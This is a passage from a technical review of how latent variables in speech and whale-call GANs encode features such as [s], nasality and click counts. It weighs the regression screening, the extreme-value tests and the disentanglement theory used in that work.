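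Two variables, z41 and z98, gave high rates of [s] despite having much lower estimates than the top seven, apparently because their effect appears mainly outside the training range. The test also included only six of the 75 variables ranked below the top 25, so one of the others could have a strong effect that the regression missed. The result of z = 5.07 is based on 31 points, one for each variable. It is good evidence that variables with higher estimates generally have more control over [s], but any single variable may be an exception.

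Neither test shows what one variable does alone within the training range, because one changed seven variables together and the other used values of ±4.5, which are outside that range. If setting z11 to −1 gives [s] in 12% of outputs and setting it to 1 gives 3%, about 130 outputs at each value would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testing all seven variables this way would take roughly 1,800 outputs, fewer than the 3,100 that Beguš labelled.

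### Nasal sounds in English and French

Chen and Elsner applied the same procedure to nasal vowels and got a much less clear-cut result. They were testing a claim they attribute to Beguš's work, that latent variables correspond almost one to one with features of speech. Nasality is a useful test because French uses nasal vowels to tell words apart, such as *pote* (buddy) and *ponte*, while English has them only before nasal consonants, as in *ban*. A network that learned the two systems as linguists describe them would need separate controls for nasal vowels in French but not in English.

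One ciwGAN was trained on 8,729 English syllable fragments, of which 5,570 ended in a stop, like the *ad* of *bad*, and 3,159 in a nasal consonant, like the *an* of *ban*. Another was trained on 4,686 French fragments: 2,577 with an ordinary vowel and a stop, 1,031 with an ordinary vowel and a nasal consonant, 1,031 with a nasal vowel and a stop, and only 47 with a nasal vowel and a nasal consonant.

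After ranking the variables by chi-square, Chen and Elsner tested the top ones on 100 random latent vectors, moving each variable from −5 to 5 in steps of 1. They also moved variables in pairs through all 121 combinations of those values, and used their detector to find the nasal sounds.

In the English network, seven variables stood out for nasal consonants, but only z13 and z90 controlled them strongly. When the two moved together, most of the effect came from z90, and z13 had no clear effect. The direction of z90's effect is uncertain because Chen and Elsner write that nasality fades as z90 rises, but also that nasal consonants tend to appear when z90 is positive. Another seven variables stood out for nasal vowels, but none changed the vowels in a regular way. The two strongest, z4 and z37, mainly affected the consonant.

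In the French network, z88 and z91 controlled nasal vowels, while other variables controlled nasal consonants. Chen and Elsner take this as evidence that the networks had learned the difference between the languages.

The French data had fewer nasal consonants relative to its size, however, and many more nasal vowels without one. To see how much the frequencies mattered, they trained two more networks on artificially balanced data. The English set had 5,570 fragments of each type. The French set had 1,031 of each of the four types, all with the vowel *o*, because most of the French nasal vowels were of that kind. The four networks produced nasal sounds under these conditions:

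| Training data | Nasal consonants | Nasal vowels |
|---|---|---|
| English | Controlled mainly by z90 | No variable with regular control |
| French | When z4 is positive, with some influence from z37 | When z88 is positive and z91 negative |
| Balanced English | Unless z60 and z68 are both negative | When neither z60 nor z71 is negative |
| Balanced French | When z60 is negative and z71 positive | When z16 is positive and z88 negative, along with nasal consonants |

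Balancing made the English and French networks more alike. The English network now had variables that affected nasal vowels, although z60 affected the consonants too. The English network also produced a few nasal vowels before a stop, a sequence its training data never contained. The French network no longer had any variable that controlled nasal vowels alone.

Oddly, the pair z4 and z37 appears in both the English and the French network, and z60 and z71 appear in both balanced networks. Latent variables are numbered arbitrarily, so two unrelated networks with 97 of them would agree on a given pair only about once in 4,700 cases. The networks may have started training from the same random weights, which could favour the same variables each time, or some numbers may have been mixed up in the write-up. Chen and Elsner don't comment on the repeated pairs. If the starting weights were the same,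 the four networks are less independent than they seem.

### Why a top-ranked variable can fail

Twelve of the fourteen top-ranked variables in the English network did not show strong or regular control of the feature they ranked highly for. There are several possible explanations, and each needs a different check.

Some of the variables may have ranked highly by luck, but luck can't fully explain the ranking for nasal consonants. If nasals occur in 36% of outputs, as in the training data, the largest slope to expect by chance among 100 variables is about 0.16. Chen and Elsner report a considerable gap after the seventh variable, which suggests that the top seven slopes were well above that level. But even a real slope of 0.16, if it continued unchanged to ±5, would move the rate of nasals from about 20% at −5 to 56% at +5, which would be obvious. Either some of the five failed variables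 had no effect, or their effects faded outside the training range.

Setting them to −1 and 1 would distinguish between these possibilities. A real slope of 0.16 would give rates of about 32% and 40%, and detecting that difference would take about 660 outputs at each setting. With an automatic detector, no one would have to label the outputs by hand.

For nasal vowels, a likelier explanation is that two features of the output occur together. Random inputs prevent latent variables from being confused with one another, but they don't separate features of the sound. In the English data, nasal vowels come before nasal consonants, so a variable that produces nasal consonants will also raise the rate of nasal vowels, and a regression on nasal vowels will rank it highly. The effect is causal, but the variable controls the whole ending of the syllable, not just the vowel's nasality.

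Keeping only the outputs without a nasal consonant, to isolate the vowel, spoils the randomisation. If a variable favours nasal consonants and an output lacks one, the other variables in that output must be offsetting its effect. The remaining outputs at the two ends of the variable's range then differ in more than that variable. It is safer to keep every output, label both features, and look for a setting that changes one without the other. Chen and Elsner found such settings in the French network, which is the best evidence in their study that the network controlled nasal vowels separately from nasal consonants.

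A detector that labels nasal consonants as nasal vowels could produce the same pattern. Testing on new outputs guards against variables that ranked high by chance, but not against this error, because the same detector labelled the outputs in both steps. Its errors may be worse in the test, since sounds generated at ±5 are probably less like the real speech it was trained on. A phonetician could check the detector's labels for fifty outputs from each end of a variable's range in an afternoon.

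Finally, the effect of a variable may depend on the values of others. If raising it creates a nasal vowel in some outputs and removes one in others, the overall rate may hardly change. The rates at each setting can't reveal this, but comparing outputs generated from the same latent vector can. Suppose that 50 of 100 vectors give a nasal vowel when the variable is at −1, and 50 do when it is at 1:

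| Effect of moving from −1 to 1 | No effect | Opposite effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal vowel appears | 0 | 20 |
| Nasal vowel disappears | 0 | 20 |
| No change | 100 | 60 |

The average effect is zero in both columns, but in one of them the variable changes the outcome in 40 cases. A variable that always pushes in the same direction could only make the vowel appear or only make it disappear. If the vowel appears in some cases and disappears in others, then, apart from labelling errors, the variable's effect depends on the other inputs. Chen and Elsner moved each variable on the same 100 vectors, so they had the outputs needed for this comparison, but they report only general patterns and the proportions of nasal sounds.

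### Do the pairs really interact?

Chen and Elsner argue that their networks represent nasality by combining latent variables. Their main evidence is a set of heat maps showing how often the detector found nasal sounds at each combination of values for two variables. In the French network, for example, nasal vowels were common mainly where z88 was positive and z91 was negative.

A pattern like this can appear without any interaction on the log-odds scale. Suppose that each variable, at its favourable end, adds 4 to the log-odds of a nasal vowel, whatever the value of the other:

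| | z91 positive | z91 negative |
|---|---|---|
| z88 negative | 0.2% | 12% |
| z88 positive | 12% | 88% |

On a heat map, this would look as if both conditions were required, even though the two effects add up. With a true interaction, the cell where both variables are unfavourable might also be 12%, so the variables would have no effect separately and a large effect together. The two cases differ only in that cell, which is the palest part of the map in both.

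The same applies to the balanced English network, which produced nasal consonants unless z60 and z68 were both negative. If the log-odds start at −2 and each positive variable adds 4, the rate is 12% when both are negative, 88% when one is positive and 99.8% when both are positive.

To test for an interaction, a researcher can calculate how much z88 changes the log-odds when z91 is negative and subtract the change when z91 is positive. In the table, the difference is zero. Chen and Elsner report no such calculation, so their maps clearly show that two variables affect the same feature but are weaker evidence that the variables interact. In the [s] study, the value of z11 at which [s] disappears varies from output to output. This can happen without an interaction, because z11 has to move further when the combined effect of the other variables strongly favours [s].

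### One variable per feature?

Chen and Elsner conclude that their results "qualify" the claim that single latent variables correspond to identifiable features. They accept that the English network fits the claim, but object that the other three networks spread nasality over several variables and in some cases used one variable for both consonants and vowels. They still agree with Beguš's broader point that GANs learn sound systems well.

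In their conclusion, Chen and Elsner attribute the claim to the [s] study, but Beguš wrote there that at least seven variables controlled [s], with no categorical line between them and the rest. He described what the network had learned as "gradient and probabilistic". The French network, with its two variables for nasal vowels, is closer to a one-to-one correspondence than his network was.

In their introduction, Chen and Elsner also present their experiments as a test of a later paper, *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021). Beguš and Zhou moved single latent variables in the same [s] network and traced the effects through its layers. Chen and Elsner read this work as suggesting an almost one-to-one correspondence between variables and features, because changing one variable could turn a sequence with [s] into one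 without it. But this result shows only that one variable is enough to make the change, at least at extreme values. Other variables may be able to do the same, and the variable they moved may also affect other features. Beguš and Zhou describe the regression as identifying the variables, in the plural, that correspond most strongly to a feature.

Code variables give stronger support for a one-to-one correspondence. Beguš trained a fiwGAN on eight words and found that six had a distinct code, each with a single peak in the regression estimates. *CiwaGAN* (2023) adds an example in which the generator controls a model of the vocal tract instead of producing sound directly. With the active code variable set to 20 instead of 1, the generator produced 100 outputs for each of nine codes, and the paper reports that the outputs for a given code were nearly always the same word.

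But the training objective of these networks rewards a recoverable code, so it should produce a clear link between codes and words. Nothing rewards a similar link for the ordinary latent variables, which Chen and Elsner tested. Their plot of the ranking covers 97 latent variables, which leaves three code variables, and they don't report what those three controlled. If a code variable carried part of the distinction between nasal and ordinary vowels, the latent variables would have had less left to control.

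Another weakness of the comparison between languages is that only one network was trained on each of the four data sets. Two networks trained on the same recordings can use their latent variables differently because they start from different random weights. The nasality study doesn't estimate how large these differences are, so it can't show that the separate controls come from French rather than from chance in training. It also has no check comparable to that of Beguš and colleagues, who trained a second network on their whale recordings, with six code variables instead of five. In both of their networks, one code variable mainly controlled the number of clicks and another had a weaker influence, although the two variables were different in each network.

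The nasality study seems to have no published reply. Šegedin and Beguš cite it among earlier uses of regression but don't discuss its objection, and they cite another study as evidence that sounds such as [s] map uniquely to latent variables. Their results partly agree with Chen and Elsner's. In a ciwGAN trained on nine words, similar vowels in different words had similar patterns of weights, but no single latent variable represented the vowel. *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN* (2025) also mentions the nasality study, as one of several that trained ciwGANs on features of individual sounds.

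No one appears to have repeated the experiments with newly trained networks either. A convincing repetition would involve training perhaps ten networks on each language from different random starting weights, screening each one separately, and counting how many variables it takes to control nasal vowels. If separate controls appeared in most of the French networks and few of the English ones, Chen and Elsner's explanation would have good support.

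## Setting variables beyond the range used in training

Several of the tests described so far set latent variables to ±4.5 or ±5, although the generators had received only values between −1 and 1 in training. Beguš treats this as a central part of his method. Within the training range, changing one variable alters the rate of [s] only modestly. Larger values make the effect easier to hear and measure, and he found that the generator still produces speech-like sounds well outside the training range. However, a variable may not have the same effect at these values as it does within that range.

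### Turning [s] up and fading it out

Beguš set z11 to −15, left the other 99 variables random, and found [s] in 87 of 100 outputs. The fitted model gives a rate of about 12% at −1, the end of the training range. At −25, he counted [s] in 96 of 100 outputs, but the hissing noise reached the maximum amplitude in all 100.

The effect continues in the direction the regression found, but it levels off. At −15, 13 of 100 outputs lacked [s]. Extending the fitted straight line to that value gives log-odds of about 14 for an average latent vector, which means fewer than one output in 1,000 should lack [s] (calculated here).

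To study the values in between, Beguš moved each of the seven top-ranked variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, generating an output at each of the 19 values. He repeated this with 29 sets of random values for the other variables, choosing sets in which at least one of the seven variables produced an [s]. As a variable moved away from the end that favours [s], the hiss usually became quieter and then vanished, and the puff of air after the stop took its place. Occasionally the hiss gradually turned into the puff.

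Beguš measured 161 of the 203 possible sequences (seven variables for each of 29 sets). In the other 42, presumably, no [s] appeared at any of the 19 values. The 161 sequences contain 1,088 measurements, about seven each. If each sequence began at the favourable extreme, the last audible [s] came on average at about 1.6 on the favourable side, so most of the fading happened before the variable entered the training range.

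The hiss could be quieter because the whole sound had become quieter, so Beguš compared the loudest point of the hiss with that of the following vowel. Relative to the vowel, the hiss faded significantly for six of the variables but not for z74. He concludes that z74 mainly affects the quality of the hiss. With only about 23 sequences per variable, though, the non-significant result for z74 doesn't rule out some fading.

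He chose ±4.5 as the limit because the loudness of [s] hardly changed beyond about ±3.5. But he plotted loudness in decibels, which is a logarithmic scale. If the amplitude of the hiss grows in proportion to the variable, moving from 1 to 2 adds 6 decibels, while moving from 3.5 to 4.5 adds about 2. The curve would therefore flatten even if the variable's influence kept growing, and the maximum amplitude at −25 suggests that the influence did keep growing.

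### What a large value does to the first layer

Because the generator's first layer adds up 100 weight matrices, each scaled by its own latent variable, a variable's share of the sum depends on how large it is compared with the other 99. The share is easy to calculate if all the matrices have the same overall size, are orthogonal (which means that they have no pattern in common), and the layer adds no constant term. A variable drawn between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the other 99 contribute 33 units to the squared signal. A variable set to t contributes t² units, and its share is

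t² / (t² + 33)

These values are calculated here under those assumptions:

| Value of one variable | Its share of the squared signal | Strength of the whole signal compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in training | 1% on average | 1.0 |
| ±1 | 3% | 1.0 |
| ±4.5 | 38% | 1.3 |
| ±15 | 87% | 2.8 |
| ±25 | 95% | 4.4 |

The shares at −15 and −25 happen to be close to the percentages of outputs with [s], but a share of 95% means that 95% of the first layer's signal comes from z11, not that 95% of outputs contain [s].

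The share also measures how much the outputs resemble one another. Under the same assumptions, the first-layer signals of two random latent vectors are uncorrelated on average in training, but their correlation is 0.95 when z11 is −25 in both. The 100 outputs at −25 are therefore variations on a single sound. Finding [s] in 96 of them is strong evidence that the matrix for z11 produces a hiss when it dominates, but the 100 outputs are closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones. Setting any other variable to 25 should also give nearly uniform outputs, whether or not they contain [s].

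The maximum amplitude has a similar explanation. WaveGAN's later layers multiply and add values and set negative results to zero. Except for the effect of the constants they add, doubling their input doubles their output, until the last layer limits every sample to between −1 and 1. Raising the size of z11 from 15 to 25 therefore mostly makes the sound louder, because its shape is already nearly fixed.

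Setting negative values to zero also makes the two extremes of a variable less like opposites. When z11 is −25, the cells of the first-layer grid that remain active are mostly those with negative weights for z11, and when it is +25, they are mostly those with positive weights. A variable could therefore produce [s] at one extreme and something unrelated at the other.

Real weights only roughly meet these assumptions. Šegedin and Beguš found that code variables in a ciwGAN have larger average weights than the ordinary latent variables. If the weights for z11 were twice the usual size, its share at −4.5 would be 71% instead of 38%. The matrices may also share patterns, especially if several variables make the same sound more likely.

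### Different kinds of hiss

The seven variables all affect whether [s] appears, so Beguš asked whether they also differ in the kind of [s] they produce. He measured the centre of gravity of the [s] (its energy-weighted average frequency) and two measures of its spectrum's shape, skew and kurtosis. For each of the 161 sequences, he compared the [s] at the variable's most extreme value with the [s] just before it vanished.

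Just before [s] vanished, the seven variables produced hisses with generally similar spectra. At the extreme values, some spectra differed clearly. The centre of gravity for z11 changed differently over the course of the hiss than for most of the other six, and z74 differed in skew. Beguš suggests that the variables jointly control the presence of [s] while each controls different properties of its sound.

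The calculation above offers a simpler explanation for why the differences appear only at the extremes. Within each set, the outputs for the seven variables share nearly all their latent values. Near the point where [s] vanishes, at about 1.6, the variable being moved supplies only about 7% of the signal, so the seven outputs should sound alike. At ±4.5 it supplies 38%, so the outputs differ more because each variable has its own matrix. Almost any seven variables that produce a hiss would show this pattern. The differences between them may be real, but the experiment doesn't show that they play a role in the generator's ordinary outputs.

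### Main function or unfamiliar state?

Beguš argues that large values can reveal a variable's underlying function. He makes the same argument about code variables in his work on ciwGAN and fiwGAN, where values well beyond those used in training made the generator produce the same word almost every time. The first-layer calculation partly supports this, since a large value does bring out the variable's own matrix. But it also means we should expect less varied outputs whatever the variable does, so uniform outputs alone are not evidence that a value has revealed the variable's underlying function.

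The main objection is that the later layers learned to process sums of many matrices, not one matrix at a time. Šegedin and Beguš raise this problem about feeding a single variable's weights directly into the later layers, a condition the generator approaches as that variable's value grows. An ordinary latent variable's weights never reach those layers alone in training, so the researchers treat the resulting sounds only as approximations of what the variable contributes.

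How much the state differs from those produced in training depends on the value and on how much the matrices overlap. If the matrices of the seven top-ranked variables contained the same [s] pattern in equal amounts, the strength of that pattern in training would depend on the sum of seven random values. That sum reaches 4.5 in the favourable direction about once in 1,000 latent vectors (calculated here), so setting z11 to −4.5 would give the later layers the pattern at a strength that was rare in training but did occur. A value of −25 would still produce a strength that never occurred in training, because seven variables within the training range can add up to at most 7.

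Beguš's results show that a variable's effect can differ inside and outside the training range. In his test of 31 variables, z41 and z98 produced high rates of [s] at ±4.5 despite their low regression estimates. When he moved them back towards zero, the [s] disappeared within the training range, the only range the regression covered. He suggests that the [s] from these variables may be a side effect of something else and probably was not encoded in training, and he left both variables out of the later analysis.

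That decision is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that extreme values reveal a variable's true effect. If they always did, z41 and z98 would be important controls for [s] that the regression had missed. Beguš requires a variable to affect [s] both inside and outside the training range. By that standard, a test at ±4.5 can support a finding only if the effect also appears within the training range.

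A variable's effect can also differ between moderate and very large values. The outputs for z14 were hard to classify at the extreme value, and Beguš reports that the target value for [s]-like outputs was closer to 2.5. Testing only the extreme value would have understated the connection between z14 and [s].

A researcher can guard against both problems by moving a variable outwards in small steps and recording where the effect begins. They should also try the same large value on several low-ranked variables. Beguš did this at ±4.5, but his published results at −15 and −25 are for z11 alone. If results from inside and outside the training range disagree, those from inside describe the generator's normal behaviour, because all its ordinary outputs come from that range.

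### Sperm whales and values up to 12.5

Beguš and colleagues rely on extreme values even more heavily in their study of sperm whales, where nobody knows in advance which features matter. They call their method "causal disentanglement with extreme values". They trained on 2,209 codas of four or five clicks, which belonged to the five most common of about 22 types. In the experiment described earlier, they moved each of the five code variables from −1 to 12.5 on the same 2,500 sets of latent values.

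They measured the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the average result at one setting and the average at a baseline:

τ(t) = (1/N) Σ Yi(t) − (1/N) Σ Yi(t′)

Here Yi(t) is the number of clicks in output i when the code variable is set to t, t′ is the baseline, and N is 2,500. Because both averages use the same latent values, random differences between the vectors cancel out. The calculation was repeated with baselines of −1 and 1 because no value is a natural baseline, as a dose of zero is in a drug trial.

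Between −1 and 1, all five code variables affected the number of clicks in similar ways, which Beguš and colleagues call entanglement. Above 1, the number kept rising with code variable 1, while the effects of the others leveled off. Beguš and colleagues conclude that code variable 1 mainly encodes the number of clicks and that large values let this main effect emerge.

They also report the average change per unit over the whole range and over the part above 1. If the steps were evenly spaced, these figures imply the following total changes in the average number of clicks (calculated here):

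| Code variable | From −1 to 1 | From 1 to 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

When the code variables are set above 1, code variable 1 clearly differs from the others in the direction of its effect. It raises the number of clicks, while three of the others lower it by about as much. Once one variable supplies most of the signal, the outputs converge on a single sound, and that alone should stop the number of clicks from changing. An effect that levels off therefore doesn't show that a code variable has stopped influencing clicks.

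The outputs also get noisier at large values, which makes them harder to measure. An automatic detector counted the clicks, accepting only peaks at least 40% as high as the tallest. If the tallest peaks have reached the maximum amplitude while smaller ones keep growing, the detector will start to count more of the smaller ones. When several sets of peaks fit its rules, it selects the one with the most even spacing. Beguš and colleagues report that code variable 1 makes codas more regular as well as longer, as longer codas often are in real whales. They regard this as a sign that the generator inferred a rule about long codas that were absent from its training data. The detector's selection of evenly spaced peaks could have contributed to that result, although it doesn't explain why only one code variable had a consistent effect.

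Their second network, with six code variables, provides better support, because one code variable (this time variable 0) again behaved differently from the others at values above 1. However, they report this check only for the number of clicks, not for the properties of the sound.

As another check, Beguš and colleagues fitted an ensemble of decision trees to the number of clicks, using all the inputs as predictors, and code variable 1 came out as the most important. This result is less convincing than it looks, because a variable with a wider range has more opportunity to affect the number of clicks. In those data, code variable 1 ranged over 13.5 units, while each latent variable ranged over only 2 and the other code variables stayed at zero.

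### Which values did the codes take in training?

The whale study describes the codes as Bernoulli variables, which can only be 0 or 1, but later gives their training range as −1 to 1. The first description matches the original fiwGAN, in which Beguš used a binary code. Unless the whale network differed from that design in a way the study doesn't report, its codes were always 0 or 1 in training.

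A value of −1 was therefore already outside the training values. This is consistent with the outputs: Beguš and colleagues report that codas emerged from noise at about −1, and that lower values produced noise too often for measurement. Going one unit below 0 degraded the outputs more than going eleven units above 1. In the first layer, a value of 5 adds more of a pattern that the later layers often received in training, whereas a value of −1 subtracts that pattern, which never happened in training.

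Part of the shared rise in clicks between −1 and 1, which looks like entanglement, may only reflect the generator recovering from noise as a code variable approaches 0. The effect within the training range is the difference between 0 and 1, which the published tables don't list separately. It would also be worth measuring this difference with other code variables switched on, because the experiment kept the other four at 0, which is only one of the 16 combinations used in training.

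The extrapolation goes much further for the average frequency of the clicks. Above 1, code variable 0 raised this frequency by about 129 hertz per unit, while the effects of the other variables were between −15 and +11 hertz per unit. But code variable 0 began to differ from the others only at around 5, five times the largest value used in training. Code variable 3 similarly stood out for its effect on how much the frequency varied between the clicks of a coda. These two results led the researchers to examine the frequencies of real codas.

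### What the whale "vowels" confirm

The published follow-up, *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025), analyses recordings of real whales and describes this as a post hoc analysis of a clue from the fiwGAN. Some codas have one strong frequency peak below 10,000 hertz, at about 5,800 hertz on average, and others have two, at about 3,800 and 6,600. The paper calls the first kind *a*-codas and the second *i*-codas, by analogy with human vowels, which also differ in the position of their frequency peaks. It also reports codas in which the peaks rise or fall from click to click, and compares these to diphthongs.

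The distinction seems to apply to whole codas rather than individual clicks. In about 78% of the 1,375 codas recorded from tagged whales, every click was of the same type. If a third of clicks were of the *i* type and each click varied independently, only about 14% of five-click codas would be uniform (calculated here). But uniformity doesn't prove that the whales control the difference, because a coda lasts less than two seconds and a physical influence such as depth would also stay nearly constant over that time.

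Depth had a correlation of 0.59 with peak frequency, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. Beguš and colleagues argue against a purely physical explanation, noting that both types occur at various depths and that one whale produced a falling and then a rising pattern while steadily diving. When two whales wore tags at the same time, both tags also recorded nearly the same pattern. The evidence that all whales use both types is weaker. The main analysis leaves out three whales with no *i*-codas on the grounds that they had few recordings, although one of them had 34 codas.

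Other researchers dispute the interpretation. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, the marine biologist Luke Rendell calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". Each click consists of several pulses, and he argues that these can create ripples in a recording that look like the reported pattern. Stephanie King, another marine biologist, thinks the difference may reflect how alert a whale is. Beguš replies that his team found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment, but that work was unpublished at the time. The follow-up acknowledges that nobody has established a meaning for the two types.

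A second paper, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), argues that the two types also behave like vowels in their relations with other properties of codas. Its 3,948 codas come from the Dominica Sperm Whale Project and were recorded between 2014 and 2018, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists found human speech like patterns in sperm whale clicks*. The fiwGAN's training data came from the same project and years, so the paper is not an independent replication.

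Beguš and colleagues had found that separate code variables in the fiwGAN represented the frequency patterns and the traditional coda types, and they cited the independence of the two as support. The 2026 paper, however, reports that coda type and vowel type interact. Separate code variables can still represent properties that interact, but independence in real codas no longer supports the finding.

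The follow-up work confirms that the property of real codas suggested by the fiwGAN's outputs was worth measuring. It doesn't confirm that code variable 0 represents the difference between *a*- and *i*-codas, because a higher average frequency is not the same as a change from two peaks to one. One could test this directly by setting code variable 0 to 0, 1 and larger values, and counting the peaks in the generated codas. If the proportion with two peaks changed between 0 and 1, the match with real codas would hold within the range used in training. If it changed only at 5 or above, the extreme values would have provided a useful clue but wouldn't show how the generator normally encodes the difference.

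## Features carried by combinations of variables

The tests described so far search for individual variables among the 100 latent variables. But a feature may depend on a direction, which is a weighted combination of many variables, and then no single variable affects it much. Whether individual variables deserve special attention depends partly on the distribution of their random values.

### Rotating the inputs

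Many image GANs draw their latent variables from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution instead of a uniform one. Take two such variables, z1 and z2, and define two new ones:

u = (z1 + z2)/√2 and v = (z2 − z1)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Two independent normal variables form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. The contribution of z1 and z2 to the first layer can be rewritten as

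z1·W1 + z2·W2 = u·(W1 + W2)/√2 + v·(W2 − W1)/√2

A second generator whose first layer has the two matrices on the right, and which draws u and v at random, produces exactly the same range of sounds, equally often. If z1 alone controlled a hiss in the first generator, with a slope of 2, then u and v would both control it in the second, with slopes of 1.41 and −1.41. The discriminator sees only the sounds, so it can't favour either version. The same holds for all 100 variables and any rotation R:

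h = b + W·z = b + (W·Rᵀ)·(R·z)

where W stands for all 100 weight matrices together and Rᵀ reverses the rotation.

Whether an effect appears as an interaction or a curve depends on the choice of axes. With u = (z1 + z2)/√2 and v = (z1 − z2)/√2, the product z1·z2 equals (u² − v²)/2, so an interaction between z1 and z2 becomes separate quadratic effects of u and v.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, conclude that with inputs of this kind the individual variables are equivalent to random directions. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, measured the difference in four image generators with normally distributed inputs. Eleven people with a background in machine learning looked at images generated while the input moved along a direction. They marked the direction as interpretable if it had a consistent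 effect and changed only one easily described property. Voynov and Babenko compared random directions, single variables and directions found by their own method, and report these average shares marked as interpretable:

| Training images | Random directions | Single variables | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces | 29% | 22% | 30% |
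| ImageNet photographs (BigGAN) | 19% | 66% | 69% |

In three of the four networks, single variables did no better than random directions. BigGAN was the exception, probably because it divides the latent vector into blocks and feeds each block to a different layer, so a rotation would mix variables that belong to different layers. Most of BigGAN's interpretable single variables changed colour or texture, while most of its interpretable random directions zoomed the image.

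### Uniform inputs

The speech networks use latent variables sampled uniformly between −1 and 1, so the possible vectors fill a cube instead of a round cloud, and most rotations change a cube. Each latent variable cannot go beyond ±1, while an equally weighted combination of all 100, scaled to the same variance, can in principle reach ±10. The axes can therefore be distinguished from other directions, and the rotation argument no longer holds exactly.

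The difference is small, though, because a sum of many independent uniform variables is nearly normal. A normal variable is more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time, compared with about 0.26% for an evenly weighted sum of 100 uniform variables (calculated here). A single uniform variable is never more than 1.73 standard deviations from its mean.

Each cell in the generator's first-layer grid is a weighted sum of this kind. Rotating the weights would preserve each cell's mean, variance and correlations with the other cells, and would hardly change its distribution unless one or two variables dominated it. The later layers could in principle still use the flat distribution of the original variables, but the sounds produced with and without the rotation would probably be so similar that training would do little to align a feature with one axis.

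The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, may have more influence. WaveGAN uses Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the course of training depends on the choice of axes even if the final quality doesn't. Experiments would be needed to determine whether this makes single variables more meaningful.

### A feature spread over 100 variables

Suppose the log-odds of a feature depend on one direction in latent space with a slope of 3. If the direction is a single latent variable, it has a slope of 3 and the other 99 have slopes of 0. If the direction is spread evenly over all 100 variables, each has a slope of 3/√100 = 0.3. Because the latent variables are independent and have equal variances, the log-odds vary by the same amount in both cases, so a model given the true direction would predict the feature about equally well.

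The screening results are very different, however. These figures assume 3,800 labelled outputs and a 7% rate, as in the [s] study (calculated here):

| | One variable | Spread over 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| True slopes | 3 for one variable, 0 for the rest | 0.3 for each |
| Rate of the feature as one relevant variable moves from −1 to 1 | From 0.1% to 35% | From 6% to 9% |
| Largest estimate to expect | About 3 | About 0.6 |
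| Lasso penalty on the true slopes | 3λ | 30λ |

In the second case each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so the largest slope expected from noise alone is about 0.34, slightly more than the true slope of 0.3. The 100 estimates would range from about 0 to 0.6, and only chance would determine their order. About 14 would pass the strict threshold of 3.5 standard errors. A researcher who reported those 14, or the top seven, would have found real effects but missed that the other variables matter just as much.

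Setting the top seven variables by hand would not expose the mistake. Moving all seven to their favourable ends would raise the rate of the feature from 7% to about 26%, but so would moving any other seven, so the apparent success would not show that the top seven are special. To detect this, the researcher has to run the same test on seven low-ranked variables. In the [s] study, several low-ranked variables that Beguš tested had almost no effect, so [s] is not spread this evenly across the variables in his network.

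The results also depend on the type of regression. Rotating the inputs to an unpenalised logistic regression rotates its slopes but doesn't change its predictions. The Lasso penalty, however, is ten times as large for a direction spread evenly over 100 variables as for an equally long direction along one variable. The Lasso is therefore biased towards explanations with few variables, whether or not the generator works that way. Additive models and decision trees also depend on the axes, since they handle variables one at a time. When several of these methods select the same few variables, part of the agreement may come from their shared dependence on the axes.

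### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A representation is disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to a separate property of the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

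Their theorem covers any set z of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, including uniform ones. For every such z, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every variable in f(z) depends on every variable in z.

The proof constructs these functions by making the inputs normal, rotating them, and changing them back. For two variables that are uniform between −1 and 1, the vector (0.6, 0) works out as follows:

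1. Convert each value to its percentile. The value 0.6 is at the 80th percentile and 0 is at the 50th.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable. This gives (0.84, 0).
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.60, 0.60).
4. Reverse the first two steps, which gives (0.45, 0.45).

Starting from (0.9, 0) instead gives (0.76, 0.76), so changing one original variable changes both new ones. Each rotation that mixes all the variables gives a different function f.

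Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether they came from z or from f(z). A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and nothing in the data favors one over the other. Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally reach a disentangled solution.

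The theorem doesn't show that a trained generator's variables are entangled or that screening is pointless. The researcher knows the latent vector behind every output and adds labels, and the theorem excludes both kinds of information. The effect of z11 on [s] depends on one set of trained weights, and the researcher can measure it. The theorem also applies less directly to uniform inputs, because the function f is then curved, and a linear first layer can absorb a rotation exactly but not a curved function.

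The theorem means we cannot assume that a network trained only on recordings must assign one variable to each property. If it does, the cause is the architecture, the optimiser, the structure of the data or chance.

Chance can have a large effect on how disentangled a model's variables are. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods for encouraging disentanglement and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the random seed. Their models were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, so the percentages may not carry over to GANs. But the result strengthens the case for training several networks on the same data.

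### Why code variables are different

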